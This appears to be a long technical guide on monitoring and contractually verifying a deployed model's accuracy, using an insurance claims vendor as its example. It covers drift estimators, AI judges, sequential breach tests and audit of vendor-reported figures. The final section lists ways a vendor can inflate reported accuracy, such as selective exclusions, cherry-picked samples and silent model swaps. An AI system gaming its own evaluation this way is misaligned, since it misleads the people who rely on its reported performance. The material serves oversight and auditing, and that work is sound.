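In the claims example, the estimate can depend heavily on which kind of shift is assumed. Suppose the model refers 3,680 claims in a month instead of the usual 2,140, and the parties record only its answers. Under covariate shift, a referred claim is as likely as before to need examining, and so is a paid claim. If the parties assume label shift instead, padded claims have doubled from 10% to 20% of the total.

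| Assumption | Missed | Sent needlessly | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 366 | 929 | 93.5% | 88% |
| Label shift | 800 | 480 | 93.6% | 80% |

The two accuracy figures happen to be nearly equal, but one assumption implies more than twice as many missed claims as the other. A vendor that had guaranteed 85% recall would be in breach under only one of these assumptions, and no one could tell from the recorded data which one is correct.

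### Predicting where the model will be wrong

Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, turned this into a monitor that runs continuously:

1. Train the second model on labelled cases to estimate how wrong the first model will be on each input.
2. On other labelled cases, choose a cut-off above which most cases really do have large errors. The team accepted at most 20% false flags.
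3. In live use, track the share of cases above the cut-off.
4. Raise an alarm when that share, after allowances for false flags and sampling error, exceeds the share of correctly flagged cases in the old data.

The statistical allowance covers the whole monitoring period, so the insurer could check the monitor daily without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm. Repeating an ordinary significance test every day would increase it. The second model doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. In the team's tests, it explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors but still ranked cases well enough.

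On four datasets with artificial shifts, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On natural shifts, it detected only 48% of the harmful ones, but about 2% of its alarms were false. The natural shifts came from training an income classifier on each US state's 2014 census data and applying it to other states and later years.

The guarantee on false alarms requires that flagged harmless cases don't become more common. A vendor can break that condition innocently, for example by improving its model on injury claims while the second model continues to flag them. The monitor would also miss the rule change that cut accuracy on complex claims to 65%, because it computes its flags from the inputs.

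### How far off the estimates are

Two recent evaluations rank the label-free methods in different orders. Białek and colleagues used US census data to predict income, employment and other facts about people. They trained five kinds of model for each state and task on 2015 data, fitted the estimators on 2016 data, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018, with 959 combinations of model and dataset after exclusions. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested the methods on image classifiers under 197 shifts. Most were artificial corruptions such as noise, and seven were skin-lesion collections from other institutions.

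The census errors are measured in standard errors, the typical chance variation in a batch's accuracy, and the image errors are in percentage points. Both sets of results include the difference-of-confidence method, which infers the change in accuracy from the change in average confidence.

| Method | Census data (standard errors) | Images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy is unchanged | 1.62 | – |
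| Confidence threshold | 1.58 | 4.4 |
| Difference of confidence | 1.13 | 10.4 |
| Average of calibrated confidence | 1.08 | 7.3 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | – |
| PAPE | 0.97 | – |

The threshold method was the best of three on images but barely better than assuming no change on the census data. A vendor therefore can't pick an estimator on its general reputation and would have to test several on its own past cases.

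The census results are good, given that chance variation between batches would produce an error of about 0.8 on this scale even if a model's true accuracy never moved. But for 2,000 claims at 95.3% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.47 points, more than the vendor's margin of 0.3. Larger batches would reduce the error from chance but not the error from a wrong assumption.

Li and colleagues found that models tend to be overconfident about common categories and underconfident about rare ones. Calibrating each category separately reduced the average error in estimated accuracy across methods from 6.6 points to 5.8, and the threshold method's error to 3.5. Other metrics were much harder to estimate. Even with separate calibration, the average error was 15 points for recall and 27 for precision, so these estimates are even less reliable for a buyer with a recall guarantee.

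*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports that older methods also perform poorly when performance shifts are large. In its tests with simple linear models, a new method had a detection power of 0.848, against about 0.14 for three other methods.

### When the old labels are incomplete too

All these methods need old cases with labels, but the insurer has labels mainly for the claims that its model referred. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for a changed mix and missing labels together. Each labelled case gets two weights, which the analyst multiplies:

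weight = density ratio × (1 ÷ chance that a case like this has a label).

In the random 5% audit of paid claims, each sampled complex claim has a weight of 40, which is 20 for the sampling rate times 2 for the fleet month's mix. With weights that large, a few unusual claims can change the result substantially. Ulichney and Coston reduce this problem by fitting a model of the expected error for each input, then using the weighted labels only to correct that model.

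The estimator was tested on US intensive-care records by taking a prediction rule from one hospital and estimating its error at three others with different patients. The patients were real, but their outcomes were simulated so that the estimates could be compared with the true error. Older patients had worse outcomes and fewer labels. The combined estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals, while estimators that corrected only for patient mix or only for missing labels could be far from the true error. The combined estimator's total error was not always the lowest, and at one hospital the uncertainty was too large to tell which estimator was best.

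In a further experiment, doctors' real decisions determined which patients had a label, because a laboratory result exists only if a doctor ordered the test. For one heart marker, the uncorrected estimate of the model's error was well below the combined estimate at two hospitals, but nobody could check which was right. Every estimator became biased when Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden factor that affected both the outcome and the chance of a label. The estimators also became biased when outcomes changed for the same inputs.

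### Correcting many cheap labels with a few true ones

Only current labels reveal a changed rule, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes a small number of them go further. A machine labels every case cheaply, people label a random few, and the cases with both labels reveal how far the machine's total is off. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimator for a mean:

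estimate = average machine label − average of (machine label − true label) on the human-labelled cases.

Suppose a machine marks each of the vendor's 20,000 answers as right or wrong, and reviewers independently check a random 1,000. The machine marks 92.9% of the other 19,000 answers as right. Among the 1,000, it marks 929 as right, but the reviewers find 953 correct, so the machine's figure is 2.4 points too low. Adding 2.4 points to 92.9% gives an estimated accuracy of 95.3%.

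Now suppose accuracy on complex claims falls to 65%, but the machine applies the old rules and still accepts 92.9%. The reviewers apply the new rules and find about 931 of the 1,000 correct. The correction shrinks to 0.2 points, which gives the correct estimate of 93.1%. CBPE would still give 95.3%.

If the human sample is random and its labels are sound, the estimate is correct on average, however bad the machine is. A 95% confidence interval built this way contains the true accuracy in about 95% of large samples even when the machine is bad, although the interval is then wider.

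The number of labels saved depends on the machine's quality. The estimator above subtracts the whole correction, and a poor machine can make it less precise than the human labels alone. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, multiply the machine's contribution by a weight chosen from the data. In large samples, their version is never less precise than the human labels alone, and it also works for recall. Applying the variance formulas from the two papers to the claims example gives the number of human labels that would be as precise as 1,000 labels plus the machine:

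| Machine accepts right answers | Machine rejects wrong answers | Whole correction | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 95% | 4,670 | 5,230 |
| 97% | 90% | 1,240 | 1,960 |
| 95% | 80% | 750 | 1,440 |

The savings are modest for the second machine, although it seems accurate. It mislabels 3.3% of claims, and the vendor's model is wrong on only 4.7%, so many of the model errors it reports are its own labeling mistakes.

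*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested whether an inexpensive AI grader run on every item, combined with a stronger one run on a sample, could detect a decline in quality. The combination cost 21% to 43% as much as using the strong grader on everything, which means that the strong grader was used on roughly 9% to 31% of the items. The savings were in AI grading, not human labels. Even with 30% of items sampled, the method missed the decline in 28% of runs. When the decline affected only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at sampling rates of 10%, 20% or 30%, but separate monitors for each topic did. The claims parties should therefore probably run the calculation separately for complex claims.

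PPI can give a wrong estimate if the human labels come from an earlier month with a different mix of claims. The second machine in the table understates accuracy by 2.7 points on simple claims and 0.4 points on complex ones. In the fleet month it accepts 90.6% of answers. Adding February's correction of 2.4 points gives 93.0%, but the true figure is 92.6%, and the 0.4-point error is larger than the vendor's margin. Weighting February's labelled claims by their density ratios reduces the correction to 2.0 points, which gives the correct 92.6%.

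Zou and colleagues note that a changed mix of cases also changes the quantity to estimate, so the analyst must say whether the accuracy estimate describes the labelled cases, the unlabelled ones or both together. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) extends the idea to true and surrogate labels that come from two populations, each with its own density ratio. Labelling a random sample of the current month's claims avoids most of this work.

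### AI judges as the cheap labels

An AI judge, a language model that grades another system's answers, now often supplies the cheap labels. Judges are quick, but their raw scores are biased. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) works through a constructed case in which a student tests whether a plain-writing mode improves an AI tool's feedback. The judge gives long answers higher scores, and plain writing is shorter, so the raw scores show no measurable effect. Correcting the scores with a random sample of human ratings shows that the feature helps, and the student can do this without identifying the judge's bias.

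*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected LLM judge can give more precise results than human labels alone if the judge is accurate enough. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the same approach to ranking systems and tests it in several ways, including a live comparison of two versions of a product.

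*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them in the Rogan-Gladen formula can give wrong results when the system under evaluation changes. The paper summarises a judge's quality as J, the share of right answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus one. A perfect judge has a J of 1 and a useless one has 0. On a set of biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

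A vendor update could have a similar effect. Suppose the judge used to reject 90% of wrong answers, but an update removes the model's obvious mistakes and the judge rejects only 70% of the wrong answers that remain. If true accuracy is 93.0%, the judge accepts 92.3% of answers, and the formula with the old error rates gives an estimate of 94.6%. The parties would need to measure the judge's error rates again after every update.

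### When the judge itself changes

An AI judge can drift too. *PromptOps* (2026) lists changes in user behaviour, company policy and the mix of cases as reasons a judge may stop agreeing with people. Rewriting the judge's instructions can correct known failures but introduce new ones on cases it used to handle well.

One response is regular human checking. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that has at least three people rate about 300 items each week. The LLM judge passes if its agreement with the majority is no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. It passed every week of a large online test. The company oversamples new items because the judge is most likely to fail on them. This suits a check on the judge, but the parties would have to weight the items before using them to estimate accuracy.

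The company behind a judge may also replace the underlying model without notice. To detect this, Li has the current judge regrade a fixed set of human-labelled examples at regular intervals. Because the examples and their labels never change, a shift in the judge's scores on them can only come from the judge. If the main quality monitor and this second monitor raise alarms close together, the rule attributes the alarms to the judge.

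Li tested this on two real changes. When the judge moved from one version of Google's Gemini to another, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the monitor attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs. By contrast, repeating a significance test with every new observation, a common practice, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

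In an insurance contract, fixed examples from the month of signing contain no fleet crashes, so testing the judge on them can't show that it grades those badly. The examples also go out of date when the insurer changes its rules, as a frozen test set does. A judge with correct new instructions would then look as if it had drifted.

### What each figure could trigger

An uncorrected AI judge shouldn't trigger any payment, since even the second machine in the table would put the vendor in breach in an ordinary month.

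Label-free estimates also can't prove whether the vendor breached the guarantee. They would show no breach in the month when accuracy on complex claims fell to 65%, and their usual errors are larger than the vendor's margin. The vendor also supplies the confidence scores, so an update that made the model more confident would raise a CBPE estimate until somebody refitted the calibration map. But a falling estimate is a good reason to label more claims immediately. The insurer could also withhold part of the fee when the estimate falls and settle up after the labels mature. It should still label the monthly random sample when the estimate is high.

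A guarantee could require the vendor to investigate when a learned error predictor raises an alarm, because the predictor's false-alarm rate has a known limit under stated conditions. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the system is still accurate, because the predictor missed about half of the harmful natural shifts in one test.

A contract could base a payment on PPI, because PPI's validity depends on a random sample and careful reviewers, which the contract can require. The validity of the other estimates depends on the kind of drift, which no contract controls. The parties should draw the sample from the month's own claims, and fix the judge's version and instructions before anyone sees the reviewers' answers. If the contract defines a label as the reviewers' verdict, the figure can be final within weeks. If it defines a label as the eventual settlement, the verdicts are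 only a forecast, and any credit based on them should be provisional.

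## Deciding from a sample whether the threshold was missed

Suppose reviewers carefully label a random sample of 400 of the month's 20,000 claims and find that the model got 379 right, or 94.75%. This doesn't settle whether the vendor kept its promise of 95% accuracy, because another sample of 400 might have given 96%. The promise therefore needs a breach rule, the calculation that decides whether the vendor missed the threshold.

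### A good vendor that fails most years

The obvious rule finds a breach whenever the observed accuracy is below 95%, which means 21 or more errors in 400. Suppose the vendor's true accuracy is 96%. Each sampled claim then has a 4% chance of being wrong, and the chance of exactly k errors follows the binomial formula

P(k) = C(400, k) × 0.04^k × 0.96^(400 − k),

where C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose k claims from 400. Adding up the chances from 21 errors upwards gives 12.7%, or about one month in eight. The chance of getting through twelve months without a finding of breach is 0.873^12, or about 19.5%. So about four times in five, this rule finds a vendor that is better than its promise in breach at least once a year.

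With the 95.3% true accuracy it had at signing, the claims vendor would fail one month in three. It would need a true accuracy of about 96.5% to bring its monthly risk of failing below 5%.

US telephone regulators met the same problem when they required the established companies to serve competitors as well as they served their own customers. Wood and Sappington (2004), in *On the design of performance measurement plans*, studied the plan that Michigan used to penalise failures. They found that a company giving equal service could still pay penalties persistently, because it earned no credit in lucky months to offset the penalties in unlucky ones.

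A second rule requires stronger evidence. From the sample, the parties compute a one-sided upper confidence bound, the highest true accuracy reasonably consistent with the result. If the true accuracy equaled the bound, a sample this bad or worse would occur 5% of the time. The vendor is in breach only if the bound is below 95%. For 379 correct answers out of 400, the bound is about 96.5%, so there is no breach. At that sample size, a breach requires at least 28 errors, an observed accuracy of 93.0% or less. A vendor whose true accuracy is exactly 95% would make at least that many errors in 4.8% of months.

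### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

Factories have long accepted or rejected batches of goods after inspecting a few items from each. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the US standards institute's engineering handbook, describes the simplest plan by two numbers (n, c), where n is the sample size and c is the largest acceptable number of defects. The first rule above is (400, 20) and the second is (400, 27).

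Each plan can go wrong in two ways. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch whose quality is at the agreed acceptable level, which here means wrongly finding a breach. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch whose quality is at a level the buyer has called unacceptable, which here means missing a breach. NIST gives typical values of 1% to 20% for both. The operating characteristic curve shows the chance of acceptance at every level of quality. This table shows the chance of finding a breach in one month, which is one minus the chance of acceptance.

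| True accuracy | Observed accuracy below 95% (21 or more errors) | 95% above the confidence bound (28 or more errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 12.7% | 0.3% |
| 95.3% | 33.3% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 44.1% | 4.8% |
| 94% | 76.5% | 22.6% |
| 92.6% | 96.4% | 64.7% |

The first rule rarely misses the month in which the fleets arrive and accuracy falls to 92.6%, but it too often penalizes good vendors. The second protects good vendors but misses the fleet month 35% of the time. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) worked through batches of 1,200 items under the standard ISO 2859-1 inspection plans and also found a low producer's risk and a high consumer's risk. When CPUC, California's utilities regulator, fixed the risk of an unfair finding against a telephone company at 10%, the estimated risk of missing a real failure was much higher.

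The parties can instead choose the error limit that makes the two risks roughly equal. A technical appendix from Massachusetts, *Balancing the Type I and Type II Error Probabilities*, describes this approach for telephone service. With a limit of 25 errors, the parties would wrongly find the claims vendor in breach in 15.1% of months if its true accuracy were 95%, and would miss a breach in 16.5% of months if it were 92.6%. Changing the limit would lower one risk but raise the other, so only more labels can reduce both.

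The outcome also depends on who has the burden of proof. If the vendor had to prove that it met 95%, with the same 5% risk of error, it could make at most 12 mistakes in 400. A vendor with a true accuracy of 96% would pass in only 19% of months. With 13 to 27 mistakes, neither side can prove its case, so the contract has to say who wins.

### How many labels the parties need

The next table shows roughly how many labels a single test needs if it is allowed a 5% chance of wrongly finding a breach when the vendor's accuracy is exactly 95%.

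| True accuracy | Labels to catch it 80% of the time | Labels to catch it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 170 | 240 |
| 92.6% | 620 | 880 |
| 94% | 3,200 | 4,500 |

Proving a shortfall half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. At half an hour per claim, 880 labels would take 440 hours a month, or nearly three full-time reviewers. The insurer should therefore decide how large a shortfall would seriously hurt it before it negotiates the sample size. Proving a one-point shortfall every month would take too many labels, but the insurer could do so once a year by pooling twelve samples of 400.

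### Two breach rules for one error rate

The US government applies both kinds of rule to the same measurement. States run the food aid programme SNAP, and reviewers check a sample of cases to estimate how much money each state pays out in error. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of State agency program performance* uses the confidence-bound rule, making a state liable when, for a second consecutive year, there is a "95 percent statistical probability" that its error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate.

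A newer law adds a rule based on the raw estimate. From October 2027, a state will pay nothing towards SNAP benefits if its estimated error rate is below 6%. It will pay 5% of the cost if the estimate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if it is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or higher, with a temporary exception for very high rates. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, point out that the average standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is then about 4.4 points wide, more than twice the width of the 5% and 10% payment bands. On 2023 figures, Montana had a 51.8% chance of paying 5% and a 47.8% chance of paying nothing. Bauer and Schanzenbach oppose the new law, and their probabilities treat each state's estimate as its true rate, but the width of the intervals comes from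 government data.

The insurer's sample of 400 also has a standard error of about 1.1 points when accuracy is near 95%. A contract that set credits in steps of one or two points from the raw monthly figure would have the same fault.

### Why monthly checks add up

The confidence-bound rule has a 4.8% risk of an unfair finding each time the parties use it. If they use it every month, a vendor whose system is exactly 95% accurate has a 45% chance of at least one unfair finding in a year.

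Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated the problem with simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. An ordinary lower confidence bound, meant to be wrong 10% of the time, kept to that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they checked it repeatedly as the data grew from 20 outcomes to 1,000, its error rate soon exceeded 10%.

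A monitoring team will see many bad months even when a model is stable. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studied a model that predicts which US mortgages borrowers will repay early. Xu kept each month's actual loans and number of early repayments, but chose at random which loans were repaid early, using a fixed relationship between the model's scores and the outcomes. The simulation reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks loans, for 2004 to 2015, and 70% for 2016 to 2025. The margins of error are wide, but most of the variation could have occurred without any change in that relationship.

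The simplest correction divides the 5% risk of wrongly failing a vendor among the twelve months. A vendor then fails a month only if it makes at least 33 errors, and one with 92.6% accuracy fails in only 28% of months, down from 65%. Requiring two failures in a row on the uncorrected test, as the SNAP rule does, cuts the yearly risk of wrongly failing a vendor with 95% accuracy to about 2.4%. But a vendor with 92.6% accuracy would fail both of the first two months only 42% of the time.

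### A running score

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, one for each sample size, with a stated probability that all of them are correct. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) contrasts it with an ordinary interval, which is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the parties can check the interval after each new label and stop sampling whenever they like.

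An e-process gives the same freedom and is easier to write into a contract. It is a running score of the evidence against the vendor. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, give a usable form. The score starts at 1, and after each labelled case the parties multiply it by

1 + λ × (z − ε).

Here z is 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, and ε is the permitted error rate. The number λ, called the bet, must be at least 0 and less than 1 ÷ ε, and the parties must fix it before they see the label. They declare a breach when the score reaches 1 ÷ δ, where δ is the risk they accept of declaring a breach unfairly.

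For the claims vendor, ε is 0.05. With λ at 0.5, each right answer multiplies the score by 0.975 and each wrong one by 1.475. If δ is 5%, the score must reach 20 before we can conclude that the vendor missed the threshold.

At exactly 95% accuracy the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.975 + 0.05 × 1.475 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 in a fair game. The gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching £20, since otherwise the game would pay out more than £1 on average. The risk of an unfair finding is therefore at most 5%, however often the parties look and however long they continue. For a vendor at 96% accuracy the risk is below 0.3%.

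If 30 of the first 400 answers are wrong, the score ends the month at about 9.9. A second such month would take it to about 98, past 20. If a vendor's accuracy were 92.6% from the start, the score would reach 20 after about 600 labels on average, or a month and a half.

Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, gives a formula that helps in choosing the bet. A fixed bet λ amounts to betting that the true error rate is ε + λ × ε × (1 − ε), which for 0.5 is 7.4%, the error rate in the fleet month. The score is therefore poor at detecting smaller shortfalls. At 94% accuracy it shrinks slowly on average. Timans and colleagues get round this by recalculating the bet after each case:

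λ = (m − ε) ÷ (v + (m − ε)²),

where m and v are the average and variance of the errors so far. They keep λ between 0 and half of its maximum, which is 10 for the claims vendor. Adapting the bet this way doesn't weaken the limit on unfair findings, because each bet uses only past results.

Good months can also delay the detection of later bad ones. After six months at 96%, the score would typically be less than a billionth, and a later fall to 92.6% could go undetected for most of a year. The parties can restart the score at intervals, but each restart adds another chance of an unfair finding. Xu's mortgage monitor starts a new confidence sequence every month and raises an alarm when the sequences no longer agree. This weakens its guarantee from a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm to an average of at least 20 months before one.

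The score also assumes that the expected error rate is at most 5% at every step. If the insurer sent all its fleet claims on Mondays, the vendor could break that condition while still averaging 95% accuracy over the month. The parties can largely avoid this by shuffling each month's sampled claims before scoring them.

### Tests on drifting models

Podkopaev and Ramdas applied confidence sequences to deployed models. Their monitor computes an upper bound on the model's error rate from labelled cases collected before launch, and a lower bound on the average error rate since launch. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than an agreed tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit even if the data keep drifting. The monitor also works when labels arrive late and in batches.

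One test used a model that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions applied to the images, only moving the digit within the frame consistently caused a harmful loss of accuracy, although it seems the least harmful to a person. In another test, fog on photographs triggered the alarm consistently only at its most severe. The monitor thus ignored changes that an alarm for changes in the inputs might have reported.

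The authors also allow a fixed limit instead of the comparison with the period before launch. A contract should probably use a fixed limit, because in their simulations 1,000 labelled cases from before launch left the baseline uncertain by about 2.5 points, roughly eight times the claims vendor's margin.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested a monitor that uses machine labels corrected by a few true ones, as in prediction-powered inference. At each step it received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. In an image test, the average error rate passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor using only true labels did so at about step 800, and a monitor without true labels never raised one. In a test on a language model answering questions, the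 error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the new monitor and step 530 with true labels alone. The gain is modest, and the team accepted a 25% risk of a false alarm, which is far too high for a finding of breach.

Timans and colleagues test whether the error rate exceeds the limit at any moment, instead of on average since launch. In experiments on unfamiliar images and on satellite photographs taken over several years, a plain running average of errors raised too many false alarms. The e-process kept false alarms under control and tracked the true error rate most closely, though with some delay.

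Cao studies when a monitor should request labels if it can get only a limited number. If it labels 1% of cases at regular intervals, a decline in accuracy that begins just after one label can't show up in the labels until about 100 cases later. Cao proves that no rule based only on past labels can avoid this kind of delay, but changes in the inputs can prompt the monitor to label more. However, a harmless change can make it request almost every label. In US census data, the inputs for Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but a model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in one and rose to 27.8% in the other.

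The running score is useful to the insurer because it remains valid if the parties label more claims when they become suspicious, provided they decide this before seeing those claims' results. An ordinary test with a fixed sample size doesn't allow that.

### Rare errors

Some buyers want 99.9% accuracy. If the model makes no errors in n randomly chosen cases, the sample supports 99.9% at the usual 95% confidence once 0.999^n falls below 5%, which takes 2,995 cases. With one error, it takes about 4,740. The insurer's 400 monthly labels would support only about 99.25%, even if the model made no errors on them.

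A vendor that barely meets a 99.9% accuracy promise can't expect to prove it. A vendor whose true accuracy is 99.95% makes errors at half the permitted rate, but it would get through 2,995 cases without an error only 22% of the time. At 99.99%, it would do so 74% of the time. For a service with a few hundred labels a month, a 99.9% promise is close to unenforceable by either side, and the parties would do better to agree on a remedy for each serious error.

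### Segments with few cases

With the mix of claims at signing, a random sample of 400 contains about 60 complex claims. If the contract sets a separate floor of 78% for complex claims and their accuracy falls to 65%, a test on 60 of them would find the breach in only about two months out of three. If the parties drew 200 simple claims and 200 complex ones, they would catch it almost every month. The standard error of the overall accuracy estimate would also fall from 1.06 percentage points to 0.94, because errors are concentrated in the complex claims. To get that estimate, the parties would have to weight the two results by each type's share of the month's claims, so they could no longer use a plain count of errors as the breach rule.

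Telephone regulators also had to decide how to test small groups. One proposal before CPUC was to pool cases for up to three months to reach a minimum of thirty, then run the test on however many had accumulated. A clause used by the telephone company Qwest, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Statistical Measurement Clause in Contracts*, specifies one statistical test for more than 30 cases and another for 30 or fewer. Specifying the test in advance prevents each side from choosing the one that favours it. As with drift alarms on many features, false findings increase with the number of segments. If a vendor's accuracy is exactly at the floor in every segment, ten separate tests a month at the 5% level would produce at least one false finding in 40% of months.

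### Samples that are not random

All these calculations assume that every covered claim had the same known chance of selection. Unfinished reviews can distort the result just as slow settlements do. Suppose reviewers can't finish 40 of the 400 claims, and all 40 are complex. If accuracy is the same as at signing, they would find about 11 errors in the other 360 and report 97.0%, while the true figure is 95.3%. The SNAP regulation adjusts for incomplete samples by adding two standard errors, multiplied by the missing share, to the error rate. Here that would add about 0.2 points, far less than the 1.7-point gap. It is safer to count a missing label against whichever party caused it to be missing.

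Errors on different claims can also be correlated. If the 400 claims came from 40 garages, ten from each, and errors at the same garage had a modest correlation of 0.05, the sample would be only about as informative as 276 independent claims. Drawing claims individually from the whole month avoids most of this problem.

### A breach rule for the claims contract

The rule below combines a running score, which detects large falls in accuracy quickly, with a yearly count, which detects small ones. The score restarts every quarter and must reach 80 to count as a miss, so the risk of wrongly finding a miss over four quarters is at most 5%. The count adds at most another 5%. The total risk is at most 10% for a vendor at exactly 95% all year, less than 2% at 95.3%, and less than 0.1% at 96%. If accuracy fell to 92.6% at the start of a quarter, the score would reach 80 within that quarter about four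 times in five. The count would detect a vendor that stayed at 94% all year about nine times in ten. If the parties reweight results to the signing mix, they need a weighted version of both tests.

1. The Vendor shall answer at least 95% of Covered Claims correctly in each month.
2. Software that both parties can inspect shall draw 400 Covered Claims at random from each month's decisions and put them in random order.
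3. Two reviewers approved by both parties shall decide the correct answer to each sampled claim within 20 working days, without seeing the model's answer. A third reviewer shall settle any disagreement.
4. If the reviewers cannot label a claim because the Vendor has not supplied a record, the claim counts as wrong. If the Insurer has not supplied it, the claim counts as right. If neither party is at fault, the software shall draw a replacement of the same claim type.
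5. The running score is 1 at the start of each quarter. Taking the sampled claims in order, the parties shall multiply the score by 0.975 for each right answer and by 1.475 for each wrong one. The Vendor is in breach if the score reaches 80 at any point in the quarter.
6. The Vendor is also in breach if 266 or more of the 4,800 claims sampled under clause 2 in a contract year are wrong.
7. Before the software draws a month's sample, the Insurer may request up to 1,600 additional random claims. These count towards the running score but not towards the yearly count.
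8. A monthly accuracy figure below 95%, a drift alarm or an estimate made without labels is not a breach, but entitles the Insurer to a joint review within ten working days.

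## Who measures, and how a buyer can check

The breach rule above relies on software that both parties can inspect and reviewers whom both approve. For many buyers, the vendor instead runs the model, keeps the log, scores the answers and sends them a figure, much as Microsoft estimates the catch rate of its own spam filter. A vendor can arrive at a flattering figure without lying, through choices that the contract leaves open. Several of these choices can move the result by more than the claims vendor's 0.3-point margin.

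### Five choices that move the figure

| Choice | What the claims vendor does | Reported | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of success | Counts needless referrals as correct in the month when 20% of claims need examining | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Logs | Loses the records of 1,000 complex claims in the fleet month | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| Exclusions | Rules 506 wrongly sorted claims out of scope in the fleet month | 95.0% | 92.6% |
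| Test sample | Draws twenty samples of 400 in the fleet month and reports the best | About 95% | 92.6% |
| Moment of an update | Measures in a week at 95.3%, then runs a cheaper version at 92.0% for three weeks | 95.3% | 92.8% |

A vendor could plausibly defend the definition in the first row, because a needless referral wastes half an hour of an adjuster's time, while an undetected padded bill may cost thousands. Some sellers of customer-service agents have similar freedom because they compute their own rate of resolved conversations. Logs can also be incomplete even when no records are lost. For example, a gunshot detector has no record of the shots it missed unless the police report them.

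The exclusions deserve a closer look because they are so cheap. In the fleet month the model sorts 18,520 of 20,000 claims correctly. If the vendor removes x wrong answers from the calculation, the figure becomes

18,520 ÷ (20,000 − x),

which reaches 95% when x is 506. That is a third of the errors but only 2.5% of the claims, so the vendor could truthfully report that its figure covers 97.5% of the month's work. A vendor that had to rule on scope before knowing which answers were wrong would find this much harder. If it removed complex claims at random, it would have to drop 3,200 of them to reach 95%. On a monthly sample of 400, about ten rulings made with the answers in view would be enough.

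### Hosted models that change without notice

A claims vendor that builds on another company's model sends it requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Dawson points out that the company providing the API can change the model without notice.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, measured how often an earlier generation of commercial AI services changed. They ran three services on each of twelve standard datasets in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. Four of the datasets were for judging the sentiment of reviews, four for recognising emotions in faces and four for recognising speech. The data were identical both times, so any difference in the results came from the service.

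Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations. Most of the changes were between one and three points, but the accuracy of Google's speech service changed by more than 20 points on one set of spoken digits. IBM's lost 7 points on another, partly because the new version often transcribed "four" as "five". Amazon's sentiment service improved on three sets of reviews and got worse on a fourth. A company can therefore announce an improved model in good faith even though the model has become worse on a particular customer's cases.

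Chen and colleagues also worked out how to check a service with fewer paid requests. They compare its confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of right answer and given answer, so the tester can see which kind of error has grown. They sort the test cases into groups by right answer and difficulty, then send more requests from the groups where the service's answers vary most. The ideal number for a group is proportional to

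share of the test set × √(1 − sum of the squared shares of each answer).

For simple claims, where the answers split 98% to 2%, the square root is 0.198. For complex claims, where they split 80% to 20%, it is 0.566. An insurer sending 2,000 test requests would then use about 670 for complex claims, instead of the 300 expected from a random draw. On real services, the method needed less than half as many requests as random sampling for the same precision, and sometimes a tenth as many.

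That approach needs labelled cases. Several newer tests don't, because they only check whether the API still serves the same model. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a test that sends the same prompts at different times, collects large samples of the output and compares them with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which drift monitors also use. It could tell whether two samples came from the same model. When the text came from a mixture of models, it also consistently detected differences in the proportions. This matters because a provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model.

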